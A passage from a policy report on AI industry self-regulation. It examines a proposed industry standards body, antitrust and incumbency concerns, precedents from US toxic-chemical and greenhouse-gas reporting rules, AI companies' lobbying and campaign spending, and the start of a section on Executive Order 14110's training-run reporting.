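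State law might also help enforce the authority's standards. If a large developer promised in its safety framework to follow them and then broke them, California might be able to seek penalties under SB 53. This would not put the authority itself under public supervision, and a developer could avoid the risk of penalties by leaving the promise out.

Hassabis argued that most funding would have to come from industry, because the body needs excellent staff and a lot of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA has public board members to guard against such conflicts of interest, but even they can acquire conflicts over time. The article recommends that industry pay for shared testing equipment, and that only neutral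 sources fund the work of deciding what "safe" means. This seems more practical than banning industry funding altogether, since few others could afford the computing power.

They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Government oversight might help protect it, but if security agencies took over, the public might never see the findings.

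### What rivals may legally agree on

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Agreeing on a common method for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon would rarely raise legal problems. An agreement to delay new models, which Hassabis's self-regulatory body could have coordinated, is much riskier because it limits what the companies sell.

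Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court held that judges should ask how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for safety. AI companies would therefore need a better argument than that slower development is safer.

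A public supervisor can help here too. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had told its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two outside brokers without giving the brokers a hearing. The Court noted that the SEC had no power to review the exchange's action. Courts have since been more willing to shield conduct that the SEC closely supervises. The Standards Authority would have no supervisor, so it could not rely on this protection.

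The companies could reduce the antitrust risk by publishing standards and leaving each developer to decide when to release a model. A 2004 statute limits the damages against standards organisations that notify the authorities, but it doesn't protect their members. Congress could go further and exempt specified safety agreements from antitrust law, much as Maxwell and colleagues proposed for voluntary pollution cuts. An exemption would need limits, because companies allowed to discuss delaying their products will find it easier to discuss prices.

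### Whether standards favour large incumbents

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

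Standards can favour large companies even when nobody intends it, because many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. If testing and auditing cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales and 10% for one with $200 million. A 30-day wait before release may also hurt a small company more if it depends on a single model.

Companies that write a standard can also make it require what they already do. In 1980 a private fire-safety association was about to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the piping that protects wires, in more buildings under its electrical code. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. Many local governments copied the code into law, so the vote kept plastic conduit out of much of the market. A plastic conduit maker sued and won,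 but the Supreme Court didn't settle the case until 1988. An AI company would probably go out of business if it had to wait eight years for a remedy.

Cohere's complaint is weaker if the authority covers only the most capable models, since smaller developers would then have nothing to pay. Testing only the leading developers would, if anything, put them at a disadvantage. The difficulty is where to set the threshold and who may change it. Under the September plan, the authority itself would decide which models need assessment. Developers of open models might have no say in the standards while their models are below the threshold, then face rules written by their competitors once they cross it. Customers might also insist on certified models, which would make certification compulsory in practice for companies that had never joined.

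The objectors have their own interests. Meta competes with the three planners, and a slowdown could reduce Nvidia's chip sales. A standard that favors incumbents is also not necessarily bad. If a small developer's model can help someone attack a power grid, the people who lose their electricity are harmed regardless of the company's size. Each requirement should be judged by whether it reduces risk enough to justify the burden on smaller rivals. Nobody can apply this test yet, because the authority has published no standards. In the meantime, voting rights for smaller companies and outside experts would meet part of Gomez's objection, and shared testing equipment paid for by the largest developers would meet another part.

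### Whether the authority would delay a law

Wallstreetcn's 李 reported that a person who once worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted another organisation would solve the problem. The person said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution, which legislators could then cite as proof that somebody is dealing with AI risk.

There is little sign that the authority has stopped a federal law so far. According to Duball, Trump opposed legislation and Congress was already at an impasse when he signed the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" and said technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. The companies hardly needed a code to prevent a federal law when one was so unlikely. Recent incidents, state laws and the administration's interventions probably gave them stronger reasons to act.

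The risk that the authority would delay a law is greater later on, if an accident or an election makes Congress willing to act. Opponents could then point to an authority that already has offices, staff and a list of certified auditors, which would be a better argument than they have now. But the authority could also give legislators tested standards to copy, just as the European carmakers' agreement left the EU with a working system for measuring emissions.

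Much depends on whether the companies still want the second half of Hassabis's proposal, in which a voluntary process becomes compulsory. Microsoft, whose chief executive praised the proposal in July, now wants to skip the voluntary stage. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for legally required government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft wants governments to build on existing industry standards but keep the final say over what those standards require.

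## How industries fought reporting rules on toxic chemicals and greenhouse gases

The US government has required thousands of companies to report toxic chemical pollution under a 1986 law and greenhouse gas emissions under a 2009 rule. Neither measure itself required companies to reduce their pollution. These are the closest precedents for an AI reporting rule. In both cases, companies kept lobbying long after reporting began, mostly over the details.

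### How the toxic chemicals register passed

The Bhopal disaster of 1984 made Americans worry about their own chemical plants. A month later they learned that a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia had leaked the same gas at least 28 times, according to *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By the end of 1985, 35 states were considering 100 bills on the public's right to know about such chemicals, according to PBS's *Trade Secrets*.

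A toxic waste bill in Congress already included public reporting for about 400 extremely toxic chemicals. In December 1985 the House voted to extend the reporting to routine emissions that threatened long-term health, and to businesses of all types, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*. The amendment passed by 212 votes to 211, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1985 Scorecard Vote*.

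In *Taxes, Torts, and the Toxics Release Inventory*, Hamilton (1997) studied the House's votes on this bill. He found that even among members with similar environmental records, votes on individual provisions depended on the costs and benefits to their own districts. He started from the premise that voters pay less attention to technical amendments than to a bill's final passage, so members may weigh different interests when voting on amendments. If so, lobbyists should have more influence over amendments than over final passage.

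The final law was narrower than the House amendment. It covered only manufacturers and left out vehicles, small businesses and many large industrial polluters. Graham (2001), in *Information as Risk Regulation*, attributes this to industry lobbying. But the provision benefited from being underestimated. According to Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest in it, because publishing information seemed weak compared with limits on pollution.

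The law created the Toxics Release Inventory, the register that researchers later used to test Responsible Care. As first designed, it applied to factories with at least ten full-time employees that made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Each covered factory must report how much of each chemical it released into the air, water and ground, or sent elsewhere for disposal.

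### What the register achieved

Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list from 1988 to 1999 fell by 46% over that period. Some companies acted before the public had seen any figures. Graham writes that the day before manufacturers sent in their first reports in 1988, the head of Monsanto told his managers that the company would eliminate 90% of its toxic air pollution in less than five years.

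The register also made campaigning easier, as Maxwell and colleagues' theory of organising costs would predict. In April 1998 the campaign group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that cost about $450,000 to create. Visitors could enter a postcode, see what local factories released, and send a ready-written message to the company's president. According to Graham and Miller, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association almost immediately warned its members that they would have to start making further cuts in their releases.

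It is much less clear how much of the 46% was due to the register. Releases fell by about 7% a year until 1993 and by only 2% a year over the next five years, perhaps because companies made the cheapest changes first. The Clean Air Act of 1990 also introduced new controls on toxic air pollution. In some categories, a few factories accounted for much of the total change. Three paper mills accounted for 40% of the fall in releases to rivers and other surface water. One had closed, one had cut production because demand was weak, and one had installed new equipment under a legal settlement with EPA.

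A study of oil refineries, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, concluded that people had overestimated the register's effect and underestimated that of ordinary pollution limits. It found that where the register did lead refineries to clean up, the most likely reason was that state and local governments used the data. The effects of the register and the limits are hard to separate because, as Graham notes, the register's unexpectedly high totals helped campaigners get stricter provisions into the Clean Air Act. Because disclosure can lead to stricter limits, companies also have a reason to resist a rule that only requires them to report information.

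The data have serious weaknesses. Factories use various methods to estimate their releases, so a reported fall may partly reflect a change of method. The register counts pounds without weighting them by toxicity, and a company can improve its figures by switching to a chemical that isn't on the list, even a more dangerous one. When Graham was writing, the figures were more than a year old by the time the public saw them.

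### Attempts to shrink the register

In the mid-1990s Senators Bob Dole and Bennett Johnston sponsored a bill that would have drastically cut the number of chemicals on the list. The bill failed, and President Clinton used it against Dole in the 1996 campaign, according to Westword's *Informed Decisions*.

Companies had more success in reducing the paperwork. From 1995, EPA let factories file a short form for a chemical if they released or otherwise managed no more than 500 pounds of it as waste. The form names the factory and the chemical but gives no quantities. The Chemical Manufacturers Association still objected that EPA had based eligibility on total waste instead of releases, according to *Industry Questions Inventory Changes*. A factory that recycled all its waste and released nothing might have to file the long form.

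In 2005 EPA proposed raising the limit tenfold, to 5,000 pounds of waste, and considered collecting reports every other year. More than 100,000 people and organisations commented, though many sent the same text, and only about 30 were in favour. EPA dropped alternate-year reporting. In December 2006 it adopted the 5,000-pound limit but allowed no more than 2,000 pounds of this to be releases.

EPA argued that the change would affect less than 1% of the pounds released nationally. GAO looked at individual places instead and found that more than 22,000 of the nearly 79,000 detailed reports could disappear. About 3,500 factories would no longer have to give any quantities. In the public database, EPA recorded each short form as the midpoint of the permitted range, now 1,000 pounds, so a factory that released 10 pounds would look the same as one that released 1,900.

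EPA estimated the savings at about $6 million a year, or only about $270 for each detailed report lost. GAO thought even this estimate was too high. It also found that EPA's working group had rejected a higher limit because it would harm the register, and that senior managers revived it at the direction of the White House budget office. The budget office disputed this account of its role.

Congress used spending bills to oppose EPA's rule loosening the reporting requirements. In May 2006 the House voted 231 to 187 to stop EPA from spending money to finish the rule, but this ban never became law. Factories could use the looser limit starting with their reports for 2006. In March 2009 Congress cancelled the change in another spending bill, and EPA restored the old requirements the next month, according to GAO.

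### Voluntary and mandatory reporting of greenhouse gases

Greenhouse gas reporting in the US began as a voluntary scheme. Section 1605(b) of the Energy Policy Act of 1992 set up a register at the Energy Department where companies could record their emissions and any cuts. A company could report on its whole business or only on projects that made it look good. In the early 2000s, a little over 200 companies and other organisations took part each year. The department suspended the scheme in 2011 after budget cuts.

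By then a mandatory rule was in force. In a late 2007 spending bill, Congress had ordered EPA to write one, and EPA issued it in 2009. It generally applies to industrial sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, and to suppliers whose fuels or industrial gases would produce that much, as J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026) explains. About 8,200 sites and suppliers report. The rule reaches far more polluters than the voluntary scheme, with its 200 organisations, although the two counts aren't directly comparable because one company may own many sites. It also doesn't let polluters choose which projects to report.

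In September 2025, EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the 47 categories covered by its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule and to postpone requirements for the remaining one, oil and gas, until 2034. It expected this to save industry $303 million a year, or roughly $37,000 for each site or supplier. In February 2026, it moved the deadline for reports on 2025 from 31 March to 30 October and left the rest of the proposal for later (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). The National Association of Manufacturers had asked for the delay (NAM, *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future*). *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that EPA expected to complete the repeal by October. As of 18 August 2026, EPA had not finalized it.

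### Why oil and gas companies defended a reporting rule

Many of the companies that have to report, including ExxonMobil and Shell, asked EPA to keep the programme. So did the American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's main trade association. The National Security Archive (2026), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, found that the industry was meanwhile trying to loosen the rule's methane requirements.

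The American Gas Association, which represents gas utilities, explained both positions in a letter to President Trump's EPA transition team four days before he returned to office in January 2025. It urged the team to keep publishing the data, which its members used to show investors and customers that they had cut methane emissions. It also asked EPA to let companies make more use of their own emission factors, which convert activity, such as operating a piece of equipment, into estimated emissions.

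The industry's main concern was a 2024 revision that added emission sources that companies had not previously reported, including very large leaks. One consultant predicted that some companies' reported emissions would rise four- to tenfold, though another later expected an overall rise of about 16%. An analyst told a private trade meeting in 2023 that the revision would be a "major PR headache". The old figures were probably too low. According to the National Security Archive, a Stanford-led study in 2024 estimated that US oil and gas sites emit about three times the amount of methane in EPA's figures.

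Companies had other reasons too. The reports help determine who pays a federal methane charge, which has been delayed until 2034. Small producers argued that the calculations were so complicated that thousands of them would face significant costs to prove they were below the threshold. This objection is fair, since a threshold saves a small company little if checking it costs nearly as much as reporting. But the small, low-producing wells that many of these companies run supply only about 6% of US oil and gas and emit around half of the industry's methane, so exempting them all would leave much of that methane unreported.

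A few companies wanted to go further. Continental Resources, an oil producer, favoured repeal, while the Ohio Oil and Gas Association suggested making the programme voluntary. Others had already argued that voluntary schemes made methane rules unnecessary, citing one created by the American Petroleum Institute. A BP executive wrote in 2017, after that scheme's first meeting, that the hope was to "stave off future regulation". He expected any law that did pass to require what companies were already doing "and not much more".

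The executive's email is unusually direct evidence that a company hoped to forestall a law with a voluntary code. It also suggests a second use for a code, which is to limit what a later law requires. But one email doesn't establish every member's motives or show that the scheme delayed anything.

### Where a reporting rule can be weakened

Both programmes let companies keep some information confidential. The 1986 law lets a company withhold a chemical's name as a trade secret if it justifies this to EPA and gives the chemical's general class. Companies objected to reporting the figures they used to calculate greenhouse gas emissions, such as the quantity of raw material, saying that rivals could use them to learn about their production. EPA postponed collecting many of these figures in 2011, and later provided software that checks some of the calculations without keeping the figures companies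 enter. An AI regulator could consider something similar for a developer that is willing to prove how much computing it used but not to reveal how it designed the model.

Congress can weaken a reporting rule without amending it by restricting how an agency spends its money. EPA's 2009 greenhouse gas reporting rule covers methane from manure on large livestock farms, but Congress has repeatedly barred the agency from spending money to collect those reports.

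| Point of attack | Toxic chemicals | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | EPA raised the limit for the short form in 2006; Congress reversed this in 2009 | Small oil and gas producers object to the cost of proving they are exempt |
| **Frequency and timing** | EPA considered alternate-year reports, then dropped the idea | EPA postponed the 2026 deadline by seven months |
| **Detail** | The law requires pounds released, with no measure of toxicity | Gas utilities want to use more of their own emission factors |
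| **Confidentiality** | Companies can hide a chemical's name | EPA postponed, then partly gave up, collecting sensitive figures |
| **Funding** | The House tried to block spending on a weaker rule | Congress blocks spending on manure reports |
| **Repeal** | A Senate bill to shorten the list of chemicals failed | EPA proposed ending 46 of 47 categories |

The toxic chemicals register survived partly because many people used it. Researchers, state officials and local campaigners relied on the data and complained when it got worse. Even some oil companies defended greenhouse gas reporting because they needed the figures. Confidential AI reports would have fewer defenders. If only one government office reads them, few people outside it will notice when they become less frequent or less detailed.

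### Where AI differs

The Chemical Manufacturers Association objected to reporting how much of a chemical a factory uses, arguing that use was "not a valid surrogate for exposure". AI developers can make a similar objection to compute thresholds, since a training run, unlike a pound of arsenic in a river, isn't harmful in itself. The register uses the amount handled only to decide who reports, much as Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter. But AI test results have no common unit like the pound, so a national total would mean little.

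Most AI rules would require only a handful of developers to report, whereas 23,461 sites reported to the toxics register in 2005. The burden on small businesses is therefore a weaker objection to AI rules, provided the reporting threshold stays high. Trade secrets are a stronger concern, because even an anonymous summary of three or four developers' plans could reveal who is doing what.

AI reports would also lack a natural local audience. People looked up the factory near their home, and members of Congress knew which plants were in their districts. The harms that frontier AI laws address could happen anywhere, so there is no obvious group of neighbours to campaign. AI reports may also be harder to check, because outsiders usually can't test a model that a developer uses only internally, whereas aircraft and satellites can detect methane that a company has left out of its reports.

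## The channels through which AI companies lobby

The chemical and oil industries fought reporting rules in Congress, inside the EPA and through the White House budget office. AI companies use similar routes, and some of their founders and investors spend heavily on elections. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry gains influence over US AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned managing information. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The counts reflect the opinions of a small group and don't measure how well each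 channel works.

| Channel | What it can change | What the public can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered lobbying** | Bills, amendments and agency budgets | Quarterly spending, topics, lobbyists' names | Who met whom, and what they asked for |
| **Trade associations** | The same, without linking a position to one company | The association's own filings | Which members pushed for what |
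| **Comments on proposed rules** | Thresholds, definitions and deadlines | Usually the full text | Whether the agency found them persuasive |
| **Campaign money** | Who wins, and what legislators dare to support | Super PACs' spending and direct donors | Donors to affiliated nonprofits |
| **Paid travel** | What congressional staff know and whom they call | Sponsor, cost and itinerary | The conversations |
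| **Access to leaders** | Executive orders, and whether a rule goes ahead | Public events and press reports | Private calls and meetings |
| **Research funding** | The evidence available to policymakers | Funding that researchers declare | Questions that nobody got funding to study |

### Registered lobbying

US companies that employ lobbyists must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

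The AI developers are catching up with older companies in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in previous years. Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). POGO may count spending differently from the Financial Times, so adding their figures would not give a reliable total for the year.

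None of these figures shows how much a company spent on AI reporting rules. Meta's $5.9 million, for example, also paid for lobbying on subjects that have little to do with frontier AI. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a company to list the bills and topics it lobbied on, the agencies and chambers of Congress it contacted, and its lobbyists' names. The company doesn't have to divide the money between topics or name the officials it met. It also doesn't have to say which side it took, so companies on opposite sides of a reporting rule could file almost identical reports.

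The law also leaves out some people and activities. An employee who spends less than 20% of their working time on lobbying generally doesn't have to register, so a chief executive can call a senator without being named in the report. State governments, which have passed most of the US laws on frontier AI, keep separate records under their own rules. Companies may also choose between two definitions of lobbying, so two companies that do the same things can report different sums. The tax code's definition includes state lobbying and appeals to the public, but counts contacts with only the most senior officials in the executive branch.

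### Trade associations

A trade association lobbies for many companies at once. It can take a position that no member wants to defend alone, and it can represent smaller companies that couldn't afford to lobby individually. But its members often disagree, and outsiders usually can't tell whose view prevailed. In the first quarter of 2026, 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Issue One campaigns for tighter rules on technology and on money in politics.

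A company can publicly support a safety law while its trade association works against it. The company may be hypocritical, or other members may have outvoted it, and lobbying disclosure reports don't show which.

### Comments on proposed rules

A federal agency must normally publish a draft of a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final rule. A company can use this stage to seek a higher compute threshold or a longer deadline after Congress has lost interest. Some researchers fear that companies will submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture".

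Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 federal dockets on AI, each a collection of documents about a proposed rule or a request for information. They started with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates, very short submissions and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664. They tested a language model on 101 hand-marked documents, then used it to extract every source cited in the comments. Their statistical model compared types of commenter at equal comment length, and allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented more than once.

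Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, a university comment nearly ten, and a civil society comment about nine. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited about two-thirds more sources than businesses, and over three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies leave legal arguments to their trade associations.

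Businesses didn't cite their own organisation's work more often than other commenters did. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters made 55% of all self-citations. Of these 38, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

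Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. This is useful evidence against a popular theory, but citations are an imperfect measure of information. A developer that describes its own computing clusters may cite nothing and still give an agency details that no university could check. Comparing comments of equal length also leaves out volume, which is central to Wagner's argument. The study couldn't test whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the dockets haven't led to one.

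### Campaign money

Companies and their executives can also try to influence which lawmakers get elected. They mostly do this through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. A super PAC must disclose its donors, but these can include nonprofits that don't have to disclose theirs.

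Two networks spent most of the AI money in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First started months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans, so it can support allies in both parties. The figures below for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Those for Public First come from *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, two pages by Transformer, a publication on AI politics.

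| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest known donors** | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Its own nonprofit, Public First Action, about $24 million by 30 September |
| **Spending for or against candidates** | $37.6 million | $26.4 million by 1 December |
| **Largest race** | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |
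| **Affiliated nonprofit with undisclosed donors** | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. It said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU, 2026). Critics suggest that Anthropic is promoting policies that would help its own business (Citation Needed, *Public First*), and both accounts could be true. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the lead committee in Public First Action's network, and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave smaller sums (Transformer, *Public First*).

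Both networks hide some of their funding. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its gift for elections. If Public First Action kept to this condition, the roughly $24 million it passed to its super PACs came from other donors, most of whom are unknown to the public. Anthropic's gift could still support election spending indirectly, because a gift that pays for an organisation's other work frees its remaining money for elections. The publication Transformer classes Public First Action's network as "pro-safety" but criticised this secrecy in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

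Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed found $80.8 million in filings for the network's super PACs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's reporting, Leading the Future also routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

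Meta has its own committees, which concentrate on state politics. According to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, they had spent only $1.9 million by June, in Texas and Illinois, and two other committees, with $45 million and $20 million, were dormant.

### What the money bought in 2026

The two networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Bores, a candidate and state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which includes reporting duties for frontier developers. An early advertisement against him said such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Leading the Future spent more against Bores than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter.

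Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a prominent supporter of regulation without electing an opponent of it. Public First lost the race despite outspending Leading the Future by almost two to one. Shortly afterwards, Fortune (2026) found that AI companies had got very little in return for their spending across 35 elections. However, Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought it was too early to call any strategy a success or a failure.

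After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge calculated from federal records. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive November race was about $5 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, Stan reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

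Democrats won control of Congress, and Republicans backed by the pro-regulation network lost too, which suggests that a general swing against the party mattered more than either network's advertising. The results therefore don't show that voters chose AI regulation. But opponents could now attack candidates for having the industry's support. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) reports that campaigns in 136 federal and governors' races ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, and that one criticised a North Carolina Republican, Laurie Buckhout, for being backed by an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message.

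A committee's win rate is a poor guide to its influence, because the committee can support candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed success in about 92% of its 2026 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. She argues that such networks get much of their power from legislators' fear of them. Election results do not show when a legislator drops a reporting bill to avoid an $8 million campaign. If so, the November defeats may have made legislators less afraid of Leading the Future, in addition to losing it a few seats, although it still has just over $20 million to spend.

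### Travel and direct access

Private organisations can pay for congressional staff to visit a company or attend a conference if the trip relates to their work and an ethics committee approves it in advance. Afterwards the staff must publish who paid, how much, and where they went. A company that employs lobbyists can usually pay only for a short trip for a one-day event, but universities and some nonprofits can host longer ones. A visit to a data centre may teach a staff member more about training runs than a week of reading, but it also lets the host choose what the visitor sees.

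Companies can help pay for congressional staff. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported a fellowship that placed six AI specialists in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society. Such fellows bring knowledge that Congress badly needs, and they do not necessarily take instructions from the donors. But an adviser who hopes to work in the industry later may hesitate to offend it.

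The heads of the largest companies can skip the other channels and speak to the president directly. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body, and executives were in contact with Trump in May before he postponed his order on AI oversight. This channel can stop a rule in days, whereas a comment on a proposed rule may take months to have any effect. It is also the hardest to study, because officials and executives seldom publish what they told each other, and the people who describe these conversations to journalists often have their own motives.

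### Research funding and safety claims

AI companies pay for academic research, sponsor conferences, and control much of the computing power and data that researchers need. Some scholars compare this with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which funded research that cast doubt on the harm they caused. The conflict of interest is real, but companies can also fund good work, and much AI safety research would be impossible without access to their models. Funding can shape policy even if researchers report every result honestly, because it influences which questions they ask.

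*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety technology can become a way to avoid regulation. A company may present evaluations, alignment techniques or the open release of a model as protection for the public, which can steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. This resembles forestalling, except that the company offers technical methods as well as promises.

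Their argument is an interpretation of how companies present these methods, and doesn't measure how often regulators change their approach as a result. A safety test can also be both useful and good publicity. California's SB 53 partly fits their account, since it lets developers write their own safety frameworks, but it also makes those frameworks enforceable. Officials need enough technical knowledge to judge whether a method does what the company claims, or they can't distinguish safety measures from publicity.

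### Why influence is hard to prove

A company can get the rule it wanted without having caused it. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that proving regulatory capture requires a definition of the public interest that others can challenge, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's wishes, and evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. Lobbying reports and super PAC filings help only with the third requirement.

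According to POGO's figures, AI lobbying rose while Congress was considering at least 99 bills related to AI. The spending may have kept bills from passing, but companies may just as well have spent more in response to the bills. Donors also prefer candidates who already agree with them, so a legislator's vote in a donor's favor after a large donation is weak evidence that the money influenced the vote.

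Counting how often an agency's documents mention a company would exaggerate the company's influence. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Tran and colleagues report that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. Love argues that they do this to prepare for lawsuits, since a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection.

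Other research on federal rules has had mixed results. Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than others, while later ones, with better data, found that they did. Computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. These studies can't detect a rule that an agency never proposed because it expected opposition. The best evidence usually comes from comparing successive drafts of a law with what a company asked for in between, or from internal messages such as the BP executive's email about methane.

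### Lobbying as a source of expertise

The main defence of lobbying is that governments don't know enough to regulate AI well without it. Developers know how long a training run takes, which tests give reliable results, and which details would help an attacker if the government published them. A legislature that refused to listen to them might demand figures nobody can calculate. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders have also supported opposing campaigns, which provides some protection because each side has a reason to expose the other's weak arguments.

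This defence is strongest for technical advice that others can check, and weak for an $8 million advertising campaign. The businesses in Tran and colleagues' study also gave agencies fewer sources to check than most other commenters did. Rival developers may still agree on points that suit them all, such as keeping test results confidential, so outsiders also need to be able to contribute. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and securing independent funding for AI research.

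A reporting rule would give governments some of the information they lack. A company that says officials know too little to regulate AI, but opposes telling them about its training runs and incidents, helps keep them uninformed. Reports alone wouldn't be enough, because an agency also needs staff who can understand them, and AI companies can usually pay such people much more.

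## The US proposal to make companies report large training runs

The US government has tried once to make AI developers report their largest training runs. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). Under the order, the Commerce Department sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

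### The executive order and the first survey

A president generally needs a statute to impose duties on companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government get military supplies from industry. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies, including to study whether US industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had mostly used this power for one-off surveys. One of these, in 1994, was about AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI analysis *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024).

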